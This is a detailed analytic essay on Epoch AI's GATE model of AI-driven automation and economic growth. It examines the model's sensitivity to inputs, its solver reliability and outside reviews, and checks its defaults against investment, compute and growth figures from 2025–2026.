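Epoch's documentation and paper give different rules for updating the planner's beliefs about how far automation will go. The documentation's example starts with a 50 per cent chance that automation stops at half of tasks, a 30 per cent chance that it stops at 80 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it reaches all of them. Once AI passes half of tasks, the documentation divides the discarded 50 per cent equally between the other two outcomes, which gives them probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent. The paper's formula scales up the two remaining probabilities in proportion, which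 gives 60 and 40 per cent. Dividing equally makes the planner slightly more confident of full automation than its original beliefs justify.

This discrepancy doesn't affect Potlogea and Ho's test, because the test has only two curves. The planner assigns equal probability to automation stopping at 30 per cent of tasks and to it reaching 100 per cent. Together with a wedge of 10, this uncertainty cuts investment in 2025 from 24 to about 15 per cent of GWP. The wedge on its own barely changes investment, so the uncertainty must cause most of the fall, unless the two strongly reinforce each other.

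Such a cut in spending has much less effect on compute. If the planner spent all the money on chips, reducing it from 24 to 15 per cent of GWP would reduce the capacity added that year by about 12 per cent, or 0.06 OOMs. If the planner spent it all on research, efficiency would grow about 6 per cent more slowly. An input can therefore cut first-year investment by more than a third while barely changing that year's growth in compute, which makes first-year investment a poor guide to the date of automation.

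### The combined run

When Potlogea and Ho also prevented workers from moving, GWP grew by 12 per cent a year at the point where AI could do 40 per cent of tasks. They compare this with the fastest growth of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Around full automation, growth still exceeded 30 per cent a year, their threshold for explosive growth.

The run changed three things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall in growth. In the default run, growth at 40 per cent automation is probably between 20 and 30 per cent, judging by the figures at lower and higher levels of automation. At the same pace of automation, preventing workers from moving would by itself reduce that to between 12 and 18 per cent. This restriction could therefore account for most or even all of the fall, with the wedge and uncertainty adding little.

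The choice of 40 per cent also weakens the test of uncertainty, because in this run the planner becomes certain of full automation once the automatable share passes 30 per cent. By 40 per cent, the earlier uncertainty affects growth only through the smaller investments it caused. A planner who believed automation might stop at 80 or 90 per cent would stay uncertain for much longer, but would also have more to gain from investing.

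Explosive growth around full automation is even less surprising. By then the planner is certain, and there are no tasks left that only people can do, so it hardly matters whether workers can move between tasks. The wedge still discourages research, but none of the add-ons stops the economy from growing by accumulating chips and ordinary capital. Testing that result would require changes such as a larger role for land, higher risk aversion or much more expensive digital workers.

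### What the choice of runs leaves out

Epoch's published runs give very little information about when automation happens. Only the claim that most tasks are automated within two decades limits the timing, and it gives no dates for individual settings. The growth results for 30, 40 and 50–70 per cent automation do not include the years in which those shares occur. If an input delayed the whole transition by ten years without changing its pace, a plot of growth against automation would look the same.

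Epoch also doesn't report how results change with T or the FLOP gap fraction, the inputs at the top of its informal ranking. Epoch's experience with the model may well justify this ranking, but readers can't check it against the published results. Words such as "typically" and "consistently" suggest that Epoch tried many settings. But Epoch doesn't give the number of runs or the ranges they covered, so readers can't tell whether exceptions were rare or Epoch tried few of the settings that would produce them.

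The playground also offers ready-made sets of inputs, such as the 5th or 95th percentile of each estimate. These are useful for exploring extremes, but a run with many inputs at their 5th percentile is not a 5th-percentile outcome. If just three of those inputs were independent, the chance of all three being at or below their 5th percentile would be about one in 8,000.

*Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) shows what a fuller analysis could look like, using energy models. It varies each input over its entire range, ranks the inputs by how much they change the results, and repeats the test with different values for the inputs held fixed. Repeating the test gives some indication of whether the ranking depends on the starting point, although it covers only some of the possible combinations.

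*Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) applies the Morris method to a model with about 350 uncertain inputs. The method changes one input at a time from many starting points and averages the sizes of the resulting changes in the output. For GATE's 35 inputs, each starting point would need 36 runs, so ten would need 360. That seems manageable for a model that Epoch says delivers results in real time, provided the solver finds good answers across the input ranges.

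In March 2025, Epoch AI promised a follow-up technical paper on GATE's predictions "in the near future". Potlogea and Ho's June post discusses some of the results but doesn't analyze them systematically. A search in October 2026 found neither the follow-up paper nor the planned sensitivity analysis.

### Epoch's conclusions

The first of Potlogea and Ho's two main conclusions from their simulations is that large accelerations in growth happen more easily than they had thought. They criticise anyone who puts the chance of growth above 30 per cent a year this century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. They are optimistic themselves, but only moderately confident. They also warn that adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal risks forcing the model to give a preferred answer.

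The second conclusion is that the world may be investing far too little in AI. GATE's initial investment is 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and it remains very large when the wedge and uncertainty are included. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason for the gap. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work, or follow one another's caution. They may also recognise something important that GATE gets wrong. Potlogea and Ho still consider the result some evidence of underinvestment, to be weighed against the harm that AI development could do to others.

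This evidence is weak as long as the cause of the gap is unknown. According to the documentation, the planner chooses the best path under the model's assumptions, so its first-year investment need not match what people actually invest. If investors have good reasons for caution that GATE omits, the gap reflects an error in the model, and the same error could make the model's growth too fast.

The case for robust growth has a similar problem, because every run assumes that a digital worker can fully replace a person on any automatable task, that robots are never a constraint, and that one planner coordinates the world's investment. Changing the inputs can't test these assumptions. Epoch AI concedes in its paper that sensitivity analyses can't fully address the model's structural limitations.

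Potlogea and Ho reply that some of the faults critics find make GATE too optimistic, while others make it too pessimistic. GATE omits obstacles to the spread of technology and the market power of AI firms, but it also omits technological progress outside AI and the possibility that AI will rapidly improve its own software. This is a fair reason not to assume that the model is too optimistic overall, but it doesn't show that the errors cancel out. They may also matter at different times. For example, a shortage of robots could delay automation for years, while faster technological progress could make growth more explosive afterwards.

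Comparing models with different structures would be a better test. RAND found that embracing AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster, a large effect but much smaller than in GATE's default run. RAND's assumptions about AI and its adoption also differ from GATE's, so this comparison doesn't show which part of GATE causes the faster growth. To find out, researchers would have to give both models matching inputs and then change their equations one at a time.

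## Outside reviews and the reliability of the solver

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of GATE, and the reviewers disagree about one of its main assumptions. The economist Ben Golub praises the model for including human work as a limit on how fast AI improves. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects in *Comments from Ryan* that GATE in effect leaves out AI that is faster or better than people at research. He thinks this flaw is fatal, although he spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper.

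Neither written review mentions T or the FLOP gap fraction, the inputs at the top of Epoch's informal ranking. Golub is most concerned about ρ and about taxes, subsidies and market failures that would change investment. Greenblatt is most concerned about software research and how quickly the world can build chip plants. (Again, most of the calculated figures below are not Epoch's own results.)

### What the reviewers would change

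Golub thinks that a constant ρ could make the model's predictions fragile. AI that does routine work for experienced staff today may supervise or replace them later, so the way people and AI complement each other will change during the transition. Epoch AI concedes this in its paper, but users of the playground can only compare one constant ρ with another. If ρ changed, the ceiling on the labour composite could fall as automation rose, which cannot happen with a constant ρ. For example, if ρ fell from −0.65 to −5 while automation rose from 50 to 70 per cent, the ceiling would fall from 5.8 to 4.2 times the composite's level without automation.

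Golub also asks what happens if automation creates new tasks for people. GATE has a fixed set of tasks, and Epoch acknowledges that some commentators expect new ones to prevent full automation. Even if people always had 1 per cent of tasks to themselves, the labour composite could still rise about 120,000-fold at the default ρ. At ρ = −5 the limit would be 250-fold, which an economy growing at 20 per cent a year would reach in about 30 years.

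He recommends adding investment wedges, which are taxes, subsidies or market failures that push investment away from the planner's choice. He thinks they could have large effects on timelines. Epoch's R&D wedge partly addresses this. Epoch says the wedge can represent too much research as well as too little, but representing too much would require a value below 1, and the permitted range is 2 to 20. Golub gives two reasons why firms might overinvest: the winner of a race may gain a monopoly, and firms don't pay for the risks they impose on others. A tax on chips might affect automation dates less than he expects. If the planner spent its $25 trillion for 2025 entirely on chips, halving that sum would reduce the capacity added that year by only 17 per cent, because of adjustment costs.

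Golub finds the formula for those costs poorly explained. For ordinary capital, the appendix cites estimates from British data that put the timescale at one to three years, but those estimates don't justify the much steeper curve for chips. He is also puzzled that more training makes hard tasks cheaper to run in GATE, since the largest models usually cost the most per token (a short piece of text). Both can be true if a larger model needs far fewer tokens. By default, ten times the training cuts the run-time compute for a newly automatable task a hundredfold. If the larger model used three times as much compute per token, it would have to finish the task with 1/300 of the tokens.

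Greenblatt asks whether including run-time compute makes any difference. It does affect automation dates, since the two inputs that govern the trade-off between training and run-time compute account for about 18 per cent of the variance in the distance to full automatability. He also points out that GATE has no category for compute used in laboratories' experiments, which he believes exceeds the compute they use for training. Reserving half of the world's AI compute for experiments would reduce training compute by 0.3 OOMs, assuming the split between training and run-time compute stayed the same.

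One of Greenblatt's three main worries can be resolved from GATE's equations. He couldn't tell whether returns to software research decline near the limits of efficiency in the model. They do, because the equations include a ceiling term. His second worry is that AI should become a better researcher as it improves, which GATE leaves out, as Potlogea and Ho acknowledge.

The third is that AI might build chip plants much faster than people can. GATE keeps the adjustment-cost inputs constant throughout a run, so even AI that can do every task doesn't ease the bottleneck. Epoch suggests lowering the exponent to represent a breakthrough in chipmaking, but the lower value would apply from 2025, years before AI could bring about the breakthrough.

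### The podcast's case against 23 per cent growth

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode on the Empiricrafting Substack. Both put the chance of growth above 20 per cent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and the GATE paper barely changed their minds.

Benzell argues that even if AI could do all non-physical work tomorrow, there would be no time to automate physical work by 2027 or to reinvest the gains. He supposes that a quarter of work can be done remotely and concludes that AI would have to take over all of it. GATE's production function supports his argument. With ordinary capital fixed, raising the automated share from 10 to 25 per cent raises output by at most 35 per cent if workers can move to other tasks, and 20 per cent if they can't. So 23 per cent growth in one year would require most of this automation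 to happen within that year, and workers to move to other tasks as it happened.

Fradkin expects obstacles that take longer to overcome, such as housing, politics and clinical trials. He adds that firms often spend years reorganising around a new technology before their output rises. None of GATE's three add-ons represents these delays, but Epoch AI says future versions may include regulations that restrict automation in some occupations.

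Both hosts think GATE's automation curve is arbitrary. The curve is a straight ramp, and the FLOP gap fraction sets where it starts. Benzell mistakenly describes it as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, with the fraction setting where it bends, but the complaint applies to a ramp too.

Benzell's objection to ρ, unlike Golub's, is that GATE uses one number for how well any two tasks substitute for each other, whether they are trimming hedges and driving buses or washing hair and cutting it. Benzell advises users to choose a low value, because a minority of tasks that nothing can replace will hold back growth even if most tasks are good substitutes. This is a good reason to test the bottom of the range.

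He criticizes the planner most strongly. He thinks the welfare function does little except determine how much the world saves, and that it does so confusingly. Actual saving depends on government deficits and on who receives the income, which would shift from workers to owners of capital as automation proceeds. A year before the episode, he had advised Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch to let users set the saving rate. Epoch uses a planner to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets will work. Golub gives this choice some support, saying that sufficiently complete markets would produce the planner's result except for the spillovers from research.

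Benzell also suggests dividing training compute by five, because competing laboratories duplicate each other's work. That would lower compute by 0.7 OOMs and so matter less than raising T by one OOM.

### Runs by outside users

When Benzell and Fradkin tried the playground, Fradkin lowered the FLOP gap fraction from 55 to 40 per cent. The surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, and full automation came "a bit later". In the equations, this change moves the onset 1.6 OOMs farther away but leaves the compute needed for full automation unchanged. The slight delay to full automation therefore fits the indirect effect described earlier, in which a narrower gap leaves less output to invest before then. But a solver error could also produce a shift that small.

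Benzell set T to its maximum of 10^41. He says this moves full automation from 2035 or 2040, with T near its default, to the second half of the century, but that growth still reaches 10 per cent within ten years. He later says growth reaches 10 per cent in 2030 in the most pessimistic version the playground allows, but he doesn't list that version's other settings. These rough figures imply that raising T by 4.5 OOMs delays full automation by at least ten years, or more than two years per OOM.

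Fradkin concludes that growth becomes extraordinary within two or three years whatever the settings. He doesn't mention trying very low ρ with workers who can't move, the combination most likely to prevent it.

Greenblatt found that the playground's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and he couldn't tell which inputs caused the difference. He gave no dates or growth rates for the scenario.

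### How the solver can mislead

GATE's solver uses gradient descent, which makes small changes to the investment path that raise lifetime welfare and stops after a set number of rounds or when small changes no longer help. But a path that no small change can improve may still be much worse than a very different path.

Equation 13 makes this kind of trap more likely. If a path never reaches the onset, every small increase in training appears wasteful. The solver could settle on that path even if a large increase would make the world much richer. The risk should be greatest when the onset is far away, which happens with a high T and a low FLOP gap fraction. If the solver were trapped in those cases, a test would exaggerate how much T delays automation.

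Gradient descent can also hide the real effect of changing an input. If two runs start from the same guess and both stop too early, their paths will resemble the guess, and therefore each other, even if their inputs are very different. The published appendix still contains a drafting note to explain how the solver avoids poor solutions, but no explanation follows.

The model's yearly time steps are another source of error. If training compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, an input that shifts the threshold for full automation by half an order of magnitude may change the reported date by a year or not at all.

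Epoch AI also divides the line of tasks into only 20 points when it allocates digital workers. Each point represents 5 per cent of tasks, or a third of an OOM of training compute at the defaults. If a whole point becomes automatable at once, growth will be uneven. Assuming that AI is cheap on the newly automated tasks and ordinary capital is fixed, output can rise from its level at 30 per cent automation by 29 per cent in a year that adds two points, and by 49 per cent in a year that adds three. At 90 per cent automation, a single point could triple output. The high initial cost of running AI on new tasks would soften these jumps.

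A small change in an input could therefore move a point from one year to the next and greatly change growth in both, so average growth over several years is a safer measure than growth in a single year, such as the 23 per cent for 2027. Golub found the playground's curves too jagged and recommended smoothing them, which would make the charts easier to read but could hide a useful warning sign. Epoch says that different time steps give similar answers if they are short enough, but it reports no such test for the number of task points.

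### Three inputs that need caution

Epoch AI warns users to be especially careful with ρ, risk aversion and the FLOP gap. When ρ is very low, output depends almost entirely on the task with the least work. At ρ = −5, a task with ten times as much work as another counts for 1/100,000 as much in the integral, so the solver gets almost no signal about whether to change the amount of work on that task.

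Epoch is wrong to say that tasks also become nearly perfect complements when ρ is just below zero, because bottlenecks weaken as ρ approaches zero. The problem near zero is that the exponent 1/ρ becomes very large in magnitude. If AI does half of all tasks, the labour composite can rise to at most 64 times its level without automation when ρ = −0.2, but to about 2 million times when ρ = −0.05.

High risk aversion (η) makes later choices almost irrelevant to the solver. At the default η of 1.45, a 1 per cent rise in consumption is worth about an eighth as much, before discounting, once people are 100 times richer than today. At an η of 6, it is worth one ten-billionth as much. Values very close to 1 also cause problems, partly because the welfare formula divides by 1 − η, which is almost zero.

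If the FLOP gap is very small, the whole transition happens in too few steps. With a FLOP gap fraction of 0.1, 83 per cent of tasks would become automatable as training compute grows by one order of magnitude, perhaps within one simulated year.

Epoch has built in two checks on the solver. One solves the model again with a much simpler plan, such as one set of choices for all the years before automation and another for the years of partial automation. If the simple plan gives higher welfare, the main solver has failed. The other check changes the welfare function so that it doesn't become flat at very high consumption, finds the best path, and scores that path with the original function. If this path scores higher than the first solution, numerical problems probably caused errors in it.

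Both checks can expose a bad path, but they cannot show that a path is the best one, and they do not test the yearly steps or the 20 task points. Epoch AI's documentation also advises changing the settings slightly when a result looks odd. A large jump in the result suggests an error, but a stable result could still be wrong if the solver makes the same error each time.

Failed runs also complicate any ranking of inputs. Epoch says extreme values may prevent the solver from finding a solution, and one of Greenblatt's runs never finished. If failures are most common at the ends of the ranges for ρ and risk aversion, an analysis that drops failed runs will make both inputs look less important than they are.

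### Davidson's ranking

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, ranked the inputs of the model from which GATE takes the FLOP gap. He moved each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while keeping the others fixed, and ranked them by their effect on takeoff speed, the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Epoch, which programmed the model, calls this exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis" in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

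| Rank | Input in Davidson's model | Counterpart in GATE | Likely importance in GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks | T | High, especially for dates |
| 2 | FLOP gap | FLOP gap fraction | High for the onset and pace, low for the date of full automation |
| 3 | How much extra research effort speeds up progress | λ | High if tested over its full range |
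| 4 | Returns to software research | Software research returns | High when T is high |
| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | None | Not applicable |
| 6 | How far remaining human tasks hold back research | None, since ρ affects only output | Not applicable |
| 7 | How far extra run-time compute can reduce training | Inference multiplier | Moderate for dates |

λ could matter even more in GATE than its third place suggests. A hundredfold rise in research spending speeds up progress 1.9 times at the default of 0.14, but 100 times when λ is 1.

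Inputs that rank high for their effect on takeoff speed don't necessarily rank high for their effect on dates. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP in his Monte Carlo simulations, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033, but takeoff shortened only from 2.9 years to 1.7. Each order of magnitude therefore changed the date by about two years, similar to the rough figure from Benzell's run.

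For a given training requirement, a wider FLOP gap slows takeoff in Davidson's model but brings full automation sooner. One reason automation comes sooner is the faster research described earlier. Another is that a wider gap brings forward the point at which Davidson assumes the world "wakes up", when AI can readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks. Spending on hardware research then grows by about 17 per cent a year, and the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

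GATE's planner foresees the whole transition and starts spending in 2025, so it doesn't need such a moment. A wider gap should therefore bring full automation forward by less in GATE than in Davidson's model.

The planner also makes the effect of T harder to interpret. In Davidson's model, a higher training requirement leaves the assumed growth rates of investment unchanged unless the user changes them. In GATE, it changes the whole investment path, so any delay in automation reflects both the higher requirement and the change in spending. Running GATE with a fixed investment path, much as Benzell suggested, would separate the two effects.

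## Measurements made since the model's release

The first two simulated years, 2025 and 2026, are almost over, so the world's actual spending on AI can stand in for the planner's, much as Benzell suggested. The data also help to show whether GATE's misses come from a wrong input, which a user can correct, or from its structure, which no setting can fix. (As before, most of the calculated figures are not Epoch's own.)

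### Investment

GATE's planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $257 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of that year, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a report on the Turkish site Hisse.net. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts their third-quarter spending at $113 billion. If they spent at least as much in the fourth quarter, their total for the year was at least $370 billion, and the planner's figure is at most 68 times that total.

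*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' own spending guidance for 2026 to $720–740 billion, or about 0.65 per cent of world output. This total includes some spending unrelated to AI but leaves out other large buyers, such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so Epoch's starting value of $200 billion a year for AI was reasonable. That value is now far too low, but updating it would probably not change the automation dates or growth rates, because the planner chooses investment anew each year and adjustment costs depend on the existing stock of compute, not on the previous year's spending.

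The investment gap itself seems to come from GATE's structure. Even with Epoch's R&D wedge and uncertainty add-on, the planner spends 15 per cent of world output, about 45 times the actual figure. Very high risk aversion might reduce this further, but GATE also lacks the lenders and shareholders who limit real companies. Its planner can draw on the whole world's output without convincing anyone that the money will come back. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies invested $497 billion, almost all of the $498 billion in cash that their operations produced. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. They lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard.

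Replacing the planner's spending with the real figure delays automation by less than the 68-fold gap in spending suggests. Under GATE's adjustment costs, spending $370 billion on chips in 2025 adds 1.6 times the starting stock of compute, and spending $25 trillion adds 5.5 times. After depreciation, the difference at the end of the year is 0.43 orders of magnitude (OOMs), or about five months of progress at one OOM a year. This difference would grow if the planner's spending stayed above actual spending. Growth during automation would also be lower, because the automatable share of tasks would rise more slowly.

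### World output

In its *World Economic Outlook* of October 2026, the International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1 per cent for 2026 and 3.4 per cent for 2027, after 3.5 per cent in 2025. These figures come from Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). GATE's default run gives growth of 23 per cent for 2027.

GATE's error is larger than it looks, because much of the growth that the IMF measures comes from technological progress outside AI, which GATE omits.

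The planner's path has failed, but low growth is not evidence against GATE's production function. The largest known training run is still below the default onset, so the equations would predict almost no growth from automation in 2026 if they used the world's actual compute. We also can't use the growth figures to determine whether ρ is −0.65 or −5, because bottlenecks hardly matter until AI takes over more tasks.

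AI is already raising measured growth in a way that GATE doesn't represent. The IMF raised its growth forecast slightly, mainly because of investment in AI infrastructure, which also helps countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia. The four companies' capital spending will rise by up to $360 billion in 2026, or about 0.3 per cent of world output. In GATE, building chips uses output but doesn't add to it until the chips do useful work, so growth from building AI infrastructure isn't a sign that the model's automation has begun.

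### The stock and price of compute

GATE begins with 10^28 eFLOP a year for running AI, which is almost certainly too low. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a single data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the speed GATE uses for an H100, that is 4.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year, or four and a half times the model's starting stock. If the planner spent its whole $25 trillion on chips in 2025, it would end the year with only 6.2 × 10^28.

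Real chips rarely run at full speed, but even at a third of it Colossus 2 would exceed the starting stock.

Adding capacity also costs much less in reality than in GATE. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle has the capacity of 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion. That figure includes the buildings and power equipment, and is about 1.7 times GATE's base price for the chips. Adding the same capacity to GATE's default stock would cost over $900 billion if done in one year, or about $155 billion if spread over two.

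A starting stock of 10^29, the top of the range, would fix only part of this. In 2025 the world would still have paid 5.5 times the plain price, and the $730 billion spent in 2026 would buy only 1.8 times as much new capacity as the $370 billion spent in 2025. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The mildest adjustment costs the playground allows would bring GATE closer to that rate, with new capacity growing 2.3-fold at 2.9 times the plain price. Large data centres take about two years to build, which supports the default timescale, so the error is more likely to be in the exponent of 4.

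Chips have also improved faster than GATE assumes. Their performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, compared with about 32 per cent a year at the start of the simulation (a continuous rate of 27.5 per cent). After nine years at the faster rate, a dollar would buy three times as much compute as it would at GATE's initial rate. The faster growth may not last, because performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

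All these corrections make compute cheaper for the planner. They would bring forward both the onset of automation and full automation, and would raise growth after automation, when the economy has to keep adding chips.

### Dates from the observed trend

The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. In September 2026, Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or ten times GATE's starting value. Fivefold annual growth from the start of 2025 would have produced a run 16 times the starting value by then, but there may be larger runs that nobody outside the companies has been able to estimate.

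These figures are for actual operations, but T is measured in effective compute, so the calculation has to include software progress. Fivefold growth is 0.70 OOMs a year, and GATE's starting rate of software progress, 70 per cent a year, adds 0.23. At the combined rate of 0.93 OOMs a year, the 8.3 OOMs to full automatability would take 8.9 years from the start of 2025. Every task would be automatable by the end of 2033, and the onset would come in mid-2027.

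Full automatability would take 5.2 years with T at 10^33 and 13.8 years with T at 10^41. Uncertainty about the growth of training compute matters much less. At the default T, fourfold growth gives 10.0 years and sixfold gives 8.2.

Training compute probably can't keep growing fivefold a year for that long. Some of the growth comes from training runs getting longer, by 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI. Developers have economic reasons to keep runs below about nine months, and the leading ones will reach that length around 2027 if runs keep lengthening at this rate. Without longer runs, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year.

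Leading developers have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once these developers use most of the chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production. Training compute would then grow 2.5-fold a year if it grew in line with new chip capacity.

The table gives the year in which every task becomes automatable, with software progress at 70 per cent a year throughout.

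| Growth of training compute | OOMs a year, with software | T = 10^33 | T = 10^36.5 | T = 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold throughout | 0.93 | 2030 | 2033 | 2038 |
| Fivefold, then 3.6-fold from 2027 | 0.93, then 0.78 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Fivefold, then 2.5-fold from 2027 | 0.93, then 0.63 | 2031 | 2037 | 2044 |

Slower growth also increases the effect of T. Each additional OOM of T adds 13 months at the present rate and 19 months at the slowest rate in the table.

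The fastest path would be difficult to pay for. The run at the end of 2033 would take about 9 × 10^31 actual operations. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49 per cent a year, enough chips to finish it within a year would cost $2.5 trillion, more than three times what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. At GATE's starting rate of hardware progress, the chips would cost $7.5 trillion. Bank of America estimates that the large data-centre companies will invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them with a cash shortfall of $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

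Even so, the dates in the middle column are no later than the 2035 or 2040 that Benzell got from the playground with T near its default. This is despite spending being far higher in GATE than in the real world. Benzell's figures are rough, but the comparison fits the other evidence that GATE makes compute too expensive.

The trend affects growth through the pace of automation. Assuming the default FLOP gap, that workers can move and that ordinary capital is fixed, a trend of 0.93 OOMs a year would raise the ceiling on output by about 26 per cent a year just after the onset. A trend of 0.63 OOMs a year would raise it by about 17 per cent a year. Actual growth would be lower if AI were still too expensive to use on the newly automatable tasks.

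### Algorithmic progress

Epoch AI cites studies which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. The default rate of software progress is at the slow end of that range. Halving every nine months corresponds to growth of about 150 per cent a year. The same paper uses about that rate, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, in its argument for the software ceiling. With that rate and fivefold growth in training compute, every task would be automatable by mid-2032, nearly a year and a half sooner.

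Both calculations use a constant rate of software progress, whereas in GATE progress slows as efficiency improves. With returns of 1.25 and research spending at its starting level, this slowdown moves the date from the end of 2033 to late 2034. More research spending would offset part of the delay.

Some measures of progress are far higher. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But this measures the cost of matching what AI can already do, which developers can reduce by copying known methods or training a small model on the answers of a large one. Reaching T in GATE requires abilities that no system has yet, so developers have no such model to copy. Cheaper chips also contribute to the fall in cost, and lower profit margins can too.

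A user who entered 900-fold growth as software progress would exhaust the default software ceiling in 16 months.

Falling costs are more useful as a check on GATE's run-time requirements. On the observed trend, the effective size of the largest training run grows 8.5-fold a year. Under GATE's default settings, a year of that growth cuts the run-time compute needed for a newly automatable task 72-fold. Better chips and software cut the cost another 2.5-fold, so the task's cost falls about 180-fold in total. Once a task no longer needs extra run-time compute, its cost falls only 2.5-fold a year.

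GATE's figure for new tasks is therefore within the observed range, but its figure for older tasks is well below that range. If older tasks got cheaper faster, AI would take over more of the work it can already do and growth would be higher, but the date of full automatability would hardly change.

### What present systems imply for the onset and T

After the adjustment for run-time compute, a training run the size of Grok 4's counts as 10^29.2 eFLOP in equation 13, below the default onset of 10^30.6. Unless a much larger run exists, GATE implies that AI in 2026 can't do any tasks it couldn't do at the start of 2025.

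The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without reasoning, the pace is 6 points a year.

There is no way to convert index points into a share of economic tasks. A 14-point rise in the index could correspond to a rise of one percentage point or ten in the share of tasks that AI can automate. Benchmarks consist mostly of problems with clear instructions and checkable answers, while GATE's tasks cover all paid work, including physical work. A system that solves most of the problems in a field may still be too unreliable to do a job in it. The index also has no score that corresponds to AI being able to do every task.

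The automated share can also be estimated from economic data. Epoch AI set its initial value to match spending on computing, which had reached about 0.1 per cent of world output by the 2000s. With GATE's production function and default stock of compute, the 2026 spending figure of 0.65 per cent gives an automated share of about 27 per cent. That is probably too high, because companies are buying much of this computing capacity for work they expect AI to do later. A higher starting share would also barely affect the distances to onset and full automatability.

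If a run of Grok 4's size did mark the onset, though, either of two corrections would fit. Raising the FLOP gap fraction from 0.55 to 0.68 leaves full automatability at the end of 2033 on the fivefold trend, while lowering T to 10^33.5 brings it forward to autumn 2030. Present abilities are therefore much better evidence about the onset than about T.

These corrections differ in how quickly the automatable share rises after the onset. Each order of magnitude of training compute adds 12 percentage points to the share with the higher fraction and 21 with the lower T. We could choose between the corrections by measuring the share well at two different levels of training compute. Growth during automation would be much faster if the lower T were right.

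The index also gives some reason to doubt how GATE handles run-time compute. The model applies the full inference multiplier from the first day of 2025, but the benefits of reasoning models, which rely partly on extra run-time compute, seem to have arrived over several years. If only half of the 2.5-OOM head start were available in 2027, the onset would come about 16 months later. Full automatability would come at the same time as before if the rest of the head start had arrived by then. Users can lower the multiplier but can't make it grow during a run.

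### Substitution between tasks

Spending on AI is better evidence about ρ than world growth is. Because ρ is negative in GATE, computing's share of output should fall as compute becomes more plentiful, unless AI takes on new tasks. Ten times as much compute on the same tasks would cut that share by 78 per cent at the default ρ, and by 37 per cent at −0.2, the weakest bottleneck the model allows.

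Revenue from computing is growing much faster than the world economy. Business Standard reported that in the third quarter of 2026, Google Cloud's revenue was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier and Amazon Web Services' was 39 per cent higher.

If this is because AI is taking on new tasks, the onset has already passed and the FLOP gap fraction or T needs correcting. If AI's work can replace other work more easily than any negative ρ allows, the problem is in the model's structure, because GATE permits only negative values of ρ. The revenue may also partly reflect hopes for the future, since cloud customers include AI developers who are spending their investors' money. Cloud revenue also includes a lot of spending on ordinary computing. It is therefore weak evidence about ρ, though it fits an early onset better than the default one.

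Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, which gives a 4 per cent gain by 2040, suggests much stronger bottlenecks than GATE's default. Reproducing that gain in GATE would require something like ρ = −5, workers who can't move, and automation that stops at about 30 per cent of tasks. But slow automation could also explain the small gain, so the figure doesn't by itself support a lower ρ.

A more direct test would track spending on a single task. Suppose AI increases the amount of translation tenfold while the amount of some other task stays the same. At the default ρ, total spending on translation, relative to the other task, would fall to 22 per cent of its earlier level. It would fall to 6 per cent if the elasticity of substitution were 0.45 and to 71 per cent if it were 0.87, the two ends of the older range from which Epoch derived its default. These results differ enough that even rough data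 could rule out part of the range. Unlike the older estimates, such data would also measure substitution between tasks directly.

The value of the elasticity would affect growth a great deal, but automation dates much less. With an elasticity of 0.87, the ceiling on output would rise three times as fast during automation as it does at the default, and with 0.45 it would rise about 28 per cent more slowly than at the default.
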